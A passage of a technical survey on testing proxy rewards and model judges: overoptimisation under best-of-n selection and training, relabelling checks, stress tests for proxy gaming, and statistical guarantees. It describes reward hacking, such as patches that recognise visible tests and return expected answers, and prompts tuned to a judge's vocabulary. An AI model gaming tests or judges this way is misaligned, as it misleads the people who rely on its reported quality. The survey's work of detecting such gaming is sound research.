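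Human labels would make the test more convincing, but they are slow to collect. Experts needed about an hour for each GDPval comparison. At that rate, one person would need more than five working weeks per new model to produce the 215 labels for a margin of 0.05.

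## Testing the proxy on outputs selected by it

A proxy can do well in every check on a random sample of outputs and still fail when someone uses it to pick the best of many outputs or to train a model. Outputs with very high proxy scores are rare in a random sample, but selection and training make them common, so the proxy's mistakes on those outputs can dominate the results. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the target reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

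### The best of 100

Suppose a judge scores patches from 0 to 1, with the scores for each bug spread evenly over that range. The scores are well calibrated except in the top 1%, so 70% of the patches that score 0.7 work. The patches in the top 1% all use a trick, such as recognising the visible tests and returning the expected answers, and none of them works.

In a random sample, the trick patches lower the correlation between score and success only from 0.58 to 0.54, and the R² from 0.33 to 0.29. With 200 labels, the standard error of that R² is about 0.05, so the evaluator would not notice the drop.

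Now suppose a coding agent writes 100 patches for each bug and submits the one with the highest score. A trick patch wins whenever there is at least one among the 100, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

| Patches per bug | Chance that a trick patch wins | Average score of the winner | Share of winners that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 81% |
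| 100 | 63% | 0.99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0% |

Choosing from ten patches is a large improvement, but choosing from 100 is worse than submitting a patch at random. The rule that a proxy captures a share of the possible improvement equal to its within-prompt correlation doesn't help here, because it assumes the proxy is about as reliable at the top of its range as elsewhere.

### Five outputs, calculated exactly

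Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case small enough to calculate without any sampling. A model can give only five outputs:

| Output | Probability | Target reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

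Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but badly overrates the two rare ones. Its correlation with the target is 0.93 on the model's ordinary outputs.

To find what selection does, put the outputs in order of proxy score and let $F_i$ be the total probability of output $i$ and everything below it. The best of $n$ samples is output $i$ if all $n$ samples are at or below $i$ but not all of them are below it, so its probability is

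$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}$$

| Samples | Average proxy A | Average target reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

With up to eight samples, selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. With more samples, it increasingly replaces c with d and then e. By 100 samples, the target reward is below its starting value and continues to fall towards 0.100, the value of output e.

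Proxy B has its largest error on the most common output. Selecting outputs with it lowers the target reward from the start, but an ordinary check would catch the problem because the correlation on random outputs is −0.43. Errors like proxy A's are more dangerous because they affect outputs that a random sample rarely includes.

### A formula for the loss

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for the target reward lost by optimising a proxy. The formula assumes the usual training objective of maximising the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the base model's. A small $\lambda$ means strong optimisation. The model that maximises this objective produces each output with its base-model probability multiplied by a weight proportional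 to $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$.

Write $r^\star$ for the target reward, $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward and $\Delta = \tilde r - r^\star$ for the proxy's error. For a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{proxy}}[r^\star] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(r^\star,\; w^\star\left(1 - \frac{\exp(\Delta/\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\exp(\Delta/\lambda)]}\right)\right)$$

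$$w^\star = \frac{\exp(r^\star/\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\exp(r^\star/\lambda)]}$$

- The left side is the loss. It compares two ideally trained models, one trained on the target reward and one on the proxy, and scores both with the target.
- $\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}$ is a covariance over the base model's outputs.
- $w^\star$ is how many times more often the target-trained model gives an output than the base model does.
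- The fraction is how many times more often the proxy-trained model gives an output than the target-trained model does. Its denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In their proof, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the fact that reweighting the base model's outputs with weights that average 1 changes the average target reward by the covariance between that reward and the weights. They apply this fact once with the target's weights and once with the proxy's, then subtract one result from the other.

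If the proxy overrates every output by the same amount, the fraction is always 1 and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the penalty matters a great deal. Overrating an output by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 1, by 12 when it is 0.2 and by 22,000 when it is 0.05 (before the denominator rescales it). Applied to Wahi's five outputs and proxy A, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Target reward after training on the target | After training on proxy A | Loss |
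|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The loss can grow even while training on the proxy still helps, as it does between the first two rows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the proxy's impact as growing exponentially when the penalty shrinks. That is true of the weights, but the loss cannot exceed the range of the target reward.

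They also prove an upper limit on the loss that is proportional to the proxy's typical error on the base model's outputs. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the constant of proportionality can be as large as 110,000, so even a tiny error on those outputs doesn't rule out a large loss.

The formula applies to a perfect optimiser, and actual training can fall well short of one. On a safety task, the largest possible gain in the optimised reward was 2.76. Picking the best of many samples gained 2.72, while the best runs of two common reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, gained 2.12 and 2.08.

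### How far a proxy can be pushed

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents in simulated tasks could earn more proxy reward but less true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this overoptimisation in language models. They used one large reward model as the target and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised against the smaller models, the target reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

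More preference data allows stronger optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence that a proxy can support grows with that logarithm. For best-of-$n$ selection the divergence is about $\log n - 1$, so ten times as many comparisons would support choosing from roughly ten times as many candidates. The constant depends on the task, so an evaluator can't use this relationship to calculate a safe number of candidates in advance.

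As selection by the proxy gets stronger, the target reward may rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other possibilities: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The paper also states a theorem that, for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the target reward can change direction at most once, whatever the target. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the median proxy score and the top 1%, plus those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-$n$ then picks a good output 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000. The theorem does hold if the average target reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases.

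This matters because HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best number of samples, looks for that single turning point. An evaluator who uses it should still label some outputs at the chosen setting. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer form of selection, which favours high scorers without always taking the highest. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for its top 5% of responses, soft selection gave about 10% more target reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ with 50 or more samples.

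### Agreement between proxy and expert during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tracked how well a proxy agreed with an expert while a model trained on the proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and, in a separate setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each model was also the basis for its own proxy judge, and a stronger model, Claude Opus, served as the expert.

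To measure agreement, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 50 or 60 prompts and had both the proxy and the expert score them. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of scores within each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. They found that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert scores.

We can expect this number to be useful because a small training step makes outputs with above-average proxy scores slightly more likely. If those outputs also tend to have above-average expert scores, the average expert score should rise. When Ye and Benton had to choose between similar proxies, the one with higher initial agreement usually led to better results.

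But agreement fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to overoptimise. One proxy learned to predict only the expert's numerical scores, without the written critiques. Each refit on fresh expert scores sharply raised its agreement, but overoptimisation returned within 200 steps. Proxies that learned from the full critiques lasted much longer before they were overoptimised.

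Positive agreement also did not guarantee progress. When Ye and Benton repeatedly rewrote the proxy's grading rubric for the story writer, the later versions sometimes had positive agreement while the expert's scores were falling. A forecast based on small training steps nearly always predicted improvement, even during these declines. They suggest this happens because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. A correlation measured just before a collapse contains little information about outputs the model has not yet started to write.

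Retraining the story writer from scratch revealed differences between the proxies that a check on ordinary outputs would have missed. The first proxy had learned only from expert feedback on the base model's stories, while later ones had also learned from feedback on stories written during training. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the base model's, but the later proxies agreed consistently better on stories written after several hundred training steps. Training on the second or third proxy improved the stories as much as training directly on expert scores had, but training on the first did not.

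These experiments cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and use a language model in place of human experts. Other studies also found that the target score fell while the proxy score rose, but at very different speeds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model whose target score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 as its proxy reward rose. The test had only 84 questions, so the size of that early drop is uncertain, but on a larger set of 320 the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. The KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence does not show that the proxy still tracks the target.

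### Relabelling at several selection strengths

An evaluator can find the point where the proxy stops tracking the target by collecting target labels for the outputs that the proxy selects. The steps for best-of-$n$ selection are as follows.

1. Choose strengths that include the one planned for real use and at least one beyond it, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates.
2. Generate 256 outputs for each of 100 or more held-out prompts and score them all with the proxy.
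3. For each prompt, take the proxy's favourite among the first output, the first 4, the first 16 and so on. Label these favourites with the target reward, without showing the raters the proxy scores or the number of candidates.
4. Plot the average proxy and target rewards against the number of candidates. If the two use different scales, first calibrate the proxy on ordinary outputs.
5. Compute the change in target reward from each strength to the next, prompt by prompt, with a 95% interval.

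Testing five selection strengths takes only about four labels per prompt, or 400 for 100 prompts, because the same output often has the highest proxy score at two strengths. For example, the highest-scoring of the first 16 outputs is also the highest-scoring of the first 4 a quarter of the time. If the change in target reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval around the average change over 100 prompts is about ±0.07. Detecting smaller declines requires more prompts.

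A widening gap between the proxy and the target calls for a different response than a falling target. In Wahi's example, the proxy already overstates the target at four samples, but going to eight still improves the outputs. The evaluator should then stop using the proxy's value to estimate the target, but can keep using the proxy to select outputs. Once the target stops rising, there is no reason to select from more samples. The target reward in that example is 0.62 with 4 samples, 0.63 with 16 and 0.35 with 64, while the proxy reward rises from 0.65 to 0.85 to 0.93. A target that levels off while the proxy keeps rising can therefore be the last sign before the target falls steeply.

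The evaluator can then keep the last strength at which the target improved, or refit the proxy with the new labels included. Refitting changes which outputs score highest, so the evaluator has to repeat the test on fresh prompts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but brings less improvement each time.

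When a proxy is used for training, it can be tested at successive checkpoints instead of at different numbers of candidates. In their experiments with grading prompts, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert scores after every 50 training steps. If the expert's average score had dropped by more than one standard deviation, they stopped training and updated the proxy. Otherwise, they continued. Frequent checks are worthwhile because Ye and Benton found that overoptimisation was hard to reverse and that its timing varied between runs that differed only in the random seed. Passing the best-of-256 test is not enough to approve a proxy for training, because training can make a model frequently produce outputs that the base model would almost never produce.

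Editing a prompt to raise a judge's approval rate also counts as selection. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects did not change.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Collecting target labels throughout training is expensive. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes a warning that doesn't need them. Its *Evaluator Stress Test* changes features of an output that should not matter, such as formatting, and checks that the meaning stays the same. If the score still changes a lot, the model may be earning its reward from those features rather than from the content.

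On 1,200 language-model outputs that people had labelled, 74.2% of the test's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the cases it should have flagged (its recall). Akter and colleagues also report that warning signs appeared before quality declined.

Precision depends on how common gaming is. If half of the 1,200 outputs gamed the proxy, the test raised a false alarm on about 27% of the honest ones. Early in training, when perhaps 5% of outputs game the proxy, the same error rates would make only about 13% of alarms correct. The test would still be useful for deciding which outputs to label first, but too unreliable for stopping a training run automatically.

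For reinforcement learning outside language models, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 labelled episodes. It is unclear how much of this is due to the stress test, because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives identical figures for the same number of episodes but attributes them to a set of six detectors. One of those detectors raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5. This detector works only where the true reward is available throughout training, as in a simulated game, and an evaluator with that access would not need a proxy.

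## What the checks can and cannot guarantee

A proxy that passes every test described so far, including relabelling of the outputs it selects, can still lead to bad choices on the next set of prompts. Passing is evidence that the proxy tracks the target reward, but it doesn't prove it. Existing proofs cover narrower claims, mostly about a model's average reward rather than which model or output to choose.

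### Three tiers of evidence

Jin and Syrgkanis sort the evidence in their paper into three tiers. The top tier is Theorem 1, their proof that randomised labels and replayed outputs are enough to recover each model's value. The middle tier contains theorems about ideal versions of the fitting methods. The bottom tier contains patterns in the benchmarks, including the R² figures and the fix-success sweep.

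One of the middle-tier theorems compares CVCI, which predicts reward directly from the text features, with CVCI-Residual, which starts from the baseline predictor and predicts its errors from the auxiliary features. If both methods find their best possible fit, CVCI-Residual does at least as well exactly when the baseline plus some linear function of the auxiliary features comes at least as close to the true reward as any linear function of the text features does. The proof is sound, but an evaluator can't check this condition because nobody knows the true reward.

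Jin and Syrgkanis warn that their experiments do not directly test the theorems' conditions. They report R², which measures how closely a set of features can follow a target, but their figures describe one stored output per task and model, and no theorem in the paper connects these figures to regret. In the sweep, the patch statistics' R² fell and Representation-EXP lost its lead as fix success gained weight. This fits their explanation well, but the sweep used one pool of patches and one label budget.

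It is possible to prove a link between R² and regret, but the result is too weak to be useful. The loss on a prompt is at most the size of the proxy's error on the best model plus the size of its error on the chosen one. With $A$ models, and $\sigma$ for the target's standard deviation over all outputs, it follows that

$$\text{Regret} \le \sigma\sqrt{2A\,(1-R^2)}$$

Regret is largest when all the proxy's error falls on the model it selects and the model with the highest target reward. With 20 models, even an R² of 0.95 allows a regret of 1.4 standard deviations. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 standard deviations would require an R² above 0.99975. Real proxies do far better than the worst case because their errors are spread over all the models, but an evaluator can only find out how much better by measuring regret.

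### Correcting a baseline predictor

The Grounded method uses randomised labels to correct a predictor fitted to the usage log. Theorem 4, also in the middle tier, shows that an ideal correction can't increase the average squared error.

Let $b = f_{\text{OBS}} - r^\star$ be the baseline predictor's error on each output, and write $\|g\|^2$ for the average of $g^2$ over the experiment's outputs. The ideal correction $h$ is the linear function of the auxiliary features that comes closest to $b$. Call the remainder $u = b - h$. The average product of $u$ and $h$ must be zero, because otherwise rescaling $h$ would bring it closer to $b$. The baseline's squared error is therefore

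$$\|b\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|h\|^2$$

Subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of the correction leaves an error of $u + (1-\alpha)h$, so the squared error becomes $\|u\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\|h\|^2$. The change is

$$-(2\alpha - \alpha^2)\,\|h\|^2$$

This is never positive for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the full correction ($\alpha = 1$) brings the largest improvement.

In practice, the evaluator has only an estimate $\tilde h$, learned from perhaps 20 or 200 labels. The error after correction is $b - \alpha\tilde h$, and expanding its square gives

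$$\|b-\alpha\tilde h\|^2 - \|b\|^2 = \alpha^2\|\tilde h\|^2 - 2\alpha\,\langle b,\tilde h\rangle$$

where $\langle b,\tilde h\rangle$ is the average product of $b$ and $\tilde h$. This change can be positive.

Suppose the ideal correction has a squared size of 0.01, or a typical bias of 0.10. The estimate adds noise with a squared size of 0.02, unrelated to both the bias and the ideal correction. Then $\|\tilde h\|^2 = 0.03$ and $\langle b,\tilde h\rangle = 0.01$, so the change is $0.03\alpha^2 - 0.02\alpha$.

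| Strength $\alpha$ | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0100 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −0.0033 |

Applying a third of the correction works best here, and applying all of it makes the predictor worse than applying none. If four times as many labels cut the noise to 0.005, applying two thirds would work best, and applying all of it would lower the squared error by 0.005 compared with applying none.

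The right strength $\alpha$ depends on the size of the bias and the noise, neither of which the evaluator knows. Tuning $\alpha$ on held-out models gives only a rough estimate when labels are scarce. Jin and Syrgkanis say that the theorem does not guarantee better results from finite samples.

### Estimates that stay valid with a poor proxy

An evaluator can get a guarantee about a model's average target reward even if the proxy is poor. To do this, the evaluator scores many outputs with the proxy, collects target labels for a small random sample, and uses that sample to measure the proxy's error.

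Suppose a judge gives a model an average score of 0.70 on 10,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same source and also scored by experts, the judge's average is 0.73 and the experts' average is 0.61. The judge overrates these 200 outputs by an average of 0.12, so the corrected estimate is $0.70 - 0.12 = 0.58$. This is lower than the experts' 0.61 because the judge scored the 200 outputs 0.03 higher than the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better than usual.

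The general formula has a tuning weight $\lambda$. With $\bar s_N$ for the proxy's average on $N$ unlabelled outputs, and $\bar s_n$ and $\bar y_n$ for the proxy's and target's averages on $n$ labelled ones,

$$\hat\mu = \lambda\,\bar s_N + \left(\bar y_n - \lambda\,\bar s_n\right)$$

Both sets of outputs are random samples from the same source, so the proxy has the same expected average on each. The two terms with $\lambda$ cancel in expectation and leave the expected target reward, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is very inaccurate. In the example, the estimate is 0.61 when $\lambda$ is 0, which ignores the judge, and 0.595 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

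Statisticians have long used this idea in simulations under the name *control variates*. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply it to the share of comparisons that one language model wins against another. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the same correction for averages and extends it to other quantities, such as regression coefficients. It also supplies a confidence interval, which for an average is

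$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-\lambda s)}{n}}$$

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that the interval is asymptotically valid, which means the chance that it contains the true value approaches 95% as both samples grow. This holds whatever the judge's quality, though a bad judge makes the interval wider.

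Prediction-powered intervals can be much more reliable than intervals based on a judge alone. Gao and colleagues tested this on translation systems by resampling from data with complete human scores. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a model judge, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals with the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human labels alone.

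The correction $\bar y_n - \bar s_n$ (for $\lambda = 1$) is the same mean residual that the transfer test examines for a new model. Here the evaluator adds it to the estimate instead of testing whether it differs significantly from zero, so having few labels leads to a wide interval rather than a false pass.

### How many labels a proxy saves

If unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the first term under the square root is negligible. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the target and proxy scores and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the estimate is then

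$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_s + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2\right)$$

The variance of the estimate is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_s$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, compared with $\sigma_y^2/n$ for labels alone. The evaluator can therefore match the precision of $n$ labels alone with $n(1-\rho^2)$ labels, a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer.

A poorly chosen $\lambda$ can make the variance higher than it would be without the proxy. If the proxy and target have the same spread and a correlation of 0.4, the best $\lambda$ is 0.4, which lowers the variance by 16%, but setting $\lambda$ to 1 raises it by 20%. The reduction is also smaller when there are few proxy scores. In the formula that Gao and colleagues derive, $\rho^2$ becomes $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$, so with equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled outputs the variance falls by only half as much.

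Held-out R² gives a quick estimate of the saving. It can't exceed the squared correlation, because drawing the best straight line through the predictions can only reduce their squared error. The auxiliary features in the summarisation benchmark had an R² of 0.161, so they would save about 16% of the labels. An evaluator who would otherwise need 500 would need about 420. (This treats the pooled R² as typical of each system. The saving for a system's average depends on the correlation across that system's own outputs.)

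A proxy that makes many errors can save much more if it correlates highly with the target. In the earlier example, 20% of the patches that passed the tests were broken, but test results had a correlation of 0.77 with working fixes, so using the tests would save up to 59% of the engineers' reviews.

Zhou and colleagues measured the possible savings using two collections of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They calculated the squared correlation for each pair of models with at least 100 votes, then averaged the results.

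| Proxy | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |

(All but GPT-4 are reward models, with 8 or 2 billion parameters.)

The reward models were fine-tuned on votes about other chatbots, excluding the one under test, so the higher savings apply to models that the proxy had not seen. When estimates were computed from repeated small samples of votes, the real savings matched the predicted ones almost exactly. An evaluator can therefore label a small pilot sample, compute the correlation, and decide whether the proxy is worth using. These proxies are now old, and a judge that agrees better with people would save more.

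*The RAT* (2026) presents a statistical model for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The paper describes adding verdicts from GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, to 200 human-labelled samples. The judge often approved outputs it should have rejected, and large numbers of its verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human labels. The paper limits this finding to the judges and setup it examined.

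According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), using a model judge helps no more than doubling the number of labels would, so it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

The squared correlation gives the same limit in a simple case. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, where $p$ is more than half, and the judge's verdicts are also right a share $p$ of the time. The judge is most useful if it never approves a wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting right ones. The saving is then

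$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

A judge that is only as accurate as the model it evaluates always saves less than half of the ground-truth labels. If both are right 80% of the time, the judge can save at most 37.5%. If it recognises 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, it saves 26%. If it approves every answer, its verdicts are still right 80% of the time, but it saves nothing.

A judge that is much more accurate than the model can exceed the limit. A judge that correctly identified 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers would save 73% of the labels for the same model. The limit therefore matters most for the strongest new models, which may be at least as good as any available judge.

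### When removing bias raises the error

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. The doubly robust correction from the summarisation benchmark is a good example. In full, the corrected estimate for model $a$ is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}(a) = \hat\mu(a) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,A_j=a}\frac{Y_j - \hat r(X_j,M_j)}{p(a)}$$

Here $\hat\mu(a)$ is the proxy's average prediction, $p(a)$ is the probability that the experiment assigns model $a$, and $\hat r$ is a proxy fitted without label $j$. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the proxy or the assignment probabilities are correct. In a randomised experiment the evaluator sets the probabilities, so the estimate is right on average even if the proxy is wrong.

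The correction helped OBS-Only and hurt EXP-Only at every label budget. The table shows the typical error in a system's average reward.

| Randomised labels | OBS-Only | OBS-Only, corrected | EXP-Only | EXP-Only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0479 | 0.0459 | 0.1092 | 0.2495 |
| 200 | 0.0479 | 0.0410 | 0.0809 | 0.1528 |
| 800 | 0.0479 | 0.0310 | 0.0604 | 0.0798 |
| Average | 0.0479 | 0.0393 | 0.0835 | 0.1607 |

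(The values of 0.0393 and 0.1607 are averages over the three budgets, not the results with 100 labels.)

For OBS-Only, removing the log's bias is worth some added noise. EXP-Only has no confounding bias to remove, so the correction mainly adds noise.

The amount of noise depends on the number of labels per system. If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, an average over five labels, the number per system at the smallest budget, has a standard error of 0.045, about as large as OBS-Only's initial error. With 800 labels, or about 40 per system, the standard error is 0.016.

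The formula also divides by the expected number of labels, not the actual number. A system with an average error of 0.10 that happens to receive eight labels instead of the expected five therefore gets a correction of 0.16. Dividing by the actual number avoids this.

Some of the remaining error is unrelated to the correction. The labels come from the training articles, but Jin and Syrgkanis compare the estimates with averages over about ten held-out articles, so an estimate that is right for the population of articles can still differ from the average it is compared with. Extrapolating the OBS-Only results to unlimited labels leaves an error of roughly 0.03, probably in large part because the held-out articles differ from the training ones.

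The correction also raised the error in their controlled simulation, by 0.013 to 0.019 for all four methods they report. But when they strengthened the users' influence on the choice of model and deliberately made the proxy poor, the correction cut the error from 0.0738 to 0.0347 with 400 labels, and from 0.0663 to 0.0154 with 3,200.

The doubly robust correction in effect fixes $\lambda$ at 1, so tuning $\lambda$ would reduce the harm. But even the best unbiased estimate that combines a few labels with a weak proxy is only slightly less noisy than the labels alone. In the same benchmark, the uncorrected Representation-EXP had an error of 0.0226 with 100 labels, about half the error of the best corrected estimate. An evaluator with five labels per model may well prefer a biased proxy, but then has no guarantee of how large the proxy's error is.

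### What the guarantees assume

The labelled outputs have to be a random sample. If the labels come from users who chose their model, the correction moves the estimate towards the log's average. In the example with generous and strict users, the estimate for model A would approach 0.76 instead of 0.60. Labelling only the cases that look interesting causes a similar bias unless the evaluator knows how likely each case was to be selected and reweights accordingly.

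An evaluator can plan an uneven sample in advance. Fisch and colleagues divide the inputs into groups, label a random sample within each group, and use a separate $\lambda$ for each. This helps when the judge is reliable for some inputs, such as questions with one factual answer, and unreliable for others, such as requests for cooking advice. They prove that when estimating averages from large samples, the variance is at most that of the ordinary method.

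The labels also have to measure the right thing. Combining a judge's scores with program tests gives a valid interval for the share of patches that pass the tests. METR found that maintainers would merge far fewer patches than pass the tests, and this gap would not show up in the calculation.

The population must also stay the same. Fisch and colleagues assume that all outputs come from one fixed distribution. A new model, a change in users' prompts, or training against the proxy each creates a different distribution, which requires new labels.

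Small samples can break the guarantee even when all of this holds. In simulations with heavy-tailed scores, Gao and colleagues found that the standard prediction-powered test gave too many false positives when there were few labels. They suggest a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce. This test was more reliable but detected fewer real differences, and it assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically. They also recommend running both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimates by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

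The intervals apply to each model separately, not to whichever model has the highest estimate. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.037 too high on average, and its 95% interval will contain the true value only about 60% of the time. Collecting new labels for that model solves this problem. A valid average doesn't show which model is best for a particular prompt.

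### Guarantees for unseen requirements

All of these guarantees take the definition of the target as given. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) try to relax this assumption by proposing *Aligned-PAC*, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. They replace the single target with a large collection of specific requirements, then ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same collection.

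Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution of examples $D$ and a threshold $\tau$ for the average loss. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call each of these a "proxy".) For a coding agent, one requirement might be that at most 5% of patches to large repositories break an existing feature. Another might be that at most 1% of patches delete an unrelated file. If $T$ is the distribution over requirements, the aim is to find a model $h$ with a low probability of violating a randomly drawn one:

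$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell(h,x)\right] > \tau\,\right]$$

A model gets no credit for beating a threshold by a wide margin, so it can't compensate for deleting files by breaking fewer features.

For their simplest guarantee, the evaluator fixes the model, draws $n$ new requirements at random, tests each on $k$ new examples, and accepts the model only if it passes all of them. Under the theorem, ruling out at 95% confidence that more than 5% of requirements fail by more than 0.10 takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total.

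The proof is short. With 35 examples, a requirement that the model misses by more than 0.10 has at least a 50% chance of showing up as a failure. If more than 5% of requirements are like this, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one. The chance of passing all 120 is then at most

$$(1-0.025)^{120} \approx 0.048$$

This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the developers trained the model, but it requires many examples when failures are supposed to be rare. A margin of 0.10 is useless for a requirement that at most 1% of patches delete a file. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples per requirement to 3,466, or about 416,000 overall. The exam can also reject good models, because a model whose true loss is exactly at the threshold will fail many of the individual tests by chance. A model has a good chance of passing only if its true loss is somewhat below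 the threshold on every requirement.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's average squared violation on the training requirements and on the whole population. Their basic method needs about 14,000 new requirements and 561,000 examples to estimate this gap to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. An error of 0.05 is still large, since a model that missed every threshold by 0.22 would have an average squared violation of only about 0.05. For smaller errors, a more elaborate method needs fewer examples than the basic one, but they prove that the number of requirements must still grow with the inverse square of the error in the worst case.

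Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method that repeatedly retrains the model with more weight on the requirements it fails, then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. This combination meets every training requirement under two strong assumptions: some single model could meet all of them with room to spare, and training comes close to the best possible model for every set of weights. This guarantee does not cover new requirements. The researchers leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it also meets new ones.

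The biggest limitation is that the exam's "unseen" requirements, though not yet sampled, still come from a distribution that somebody constructed. If nobody thought to include a requirement about deleting files, a model that deletes them can pass. A collection with 100 variations on each of ten ideas also tests little more than ten ideas. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this problem and suggest having an AI agent propose requirements, though the agent may share the blind spots of the model under test.

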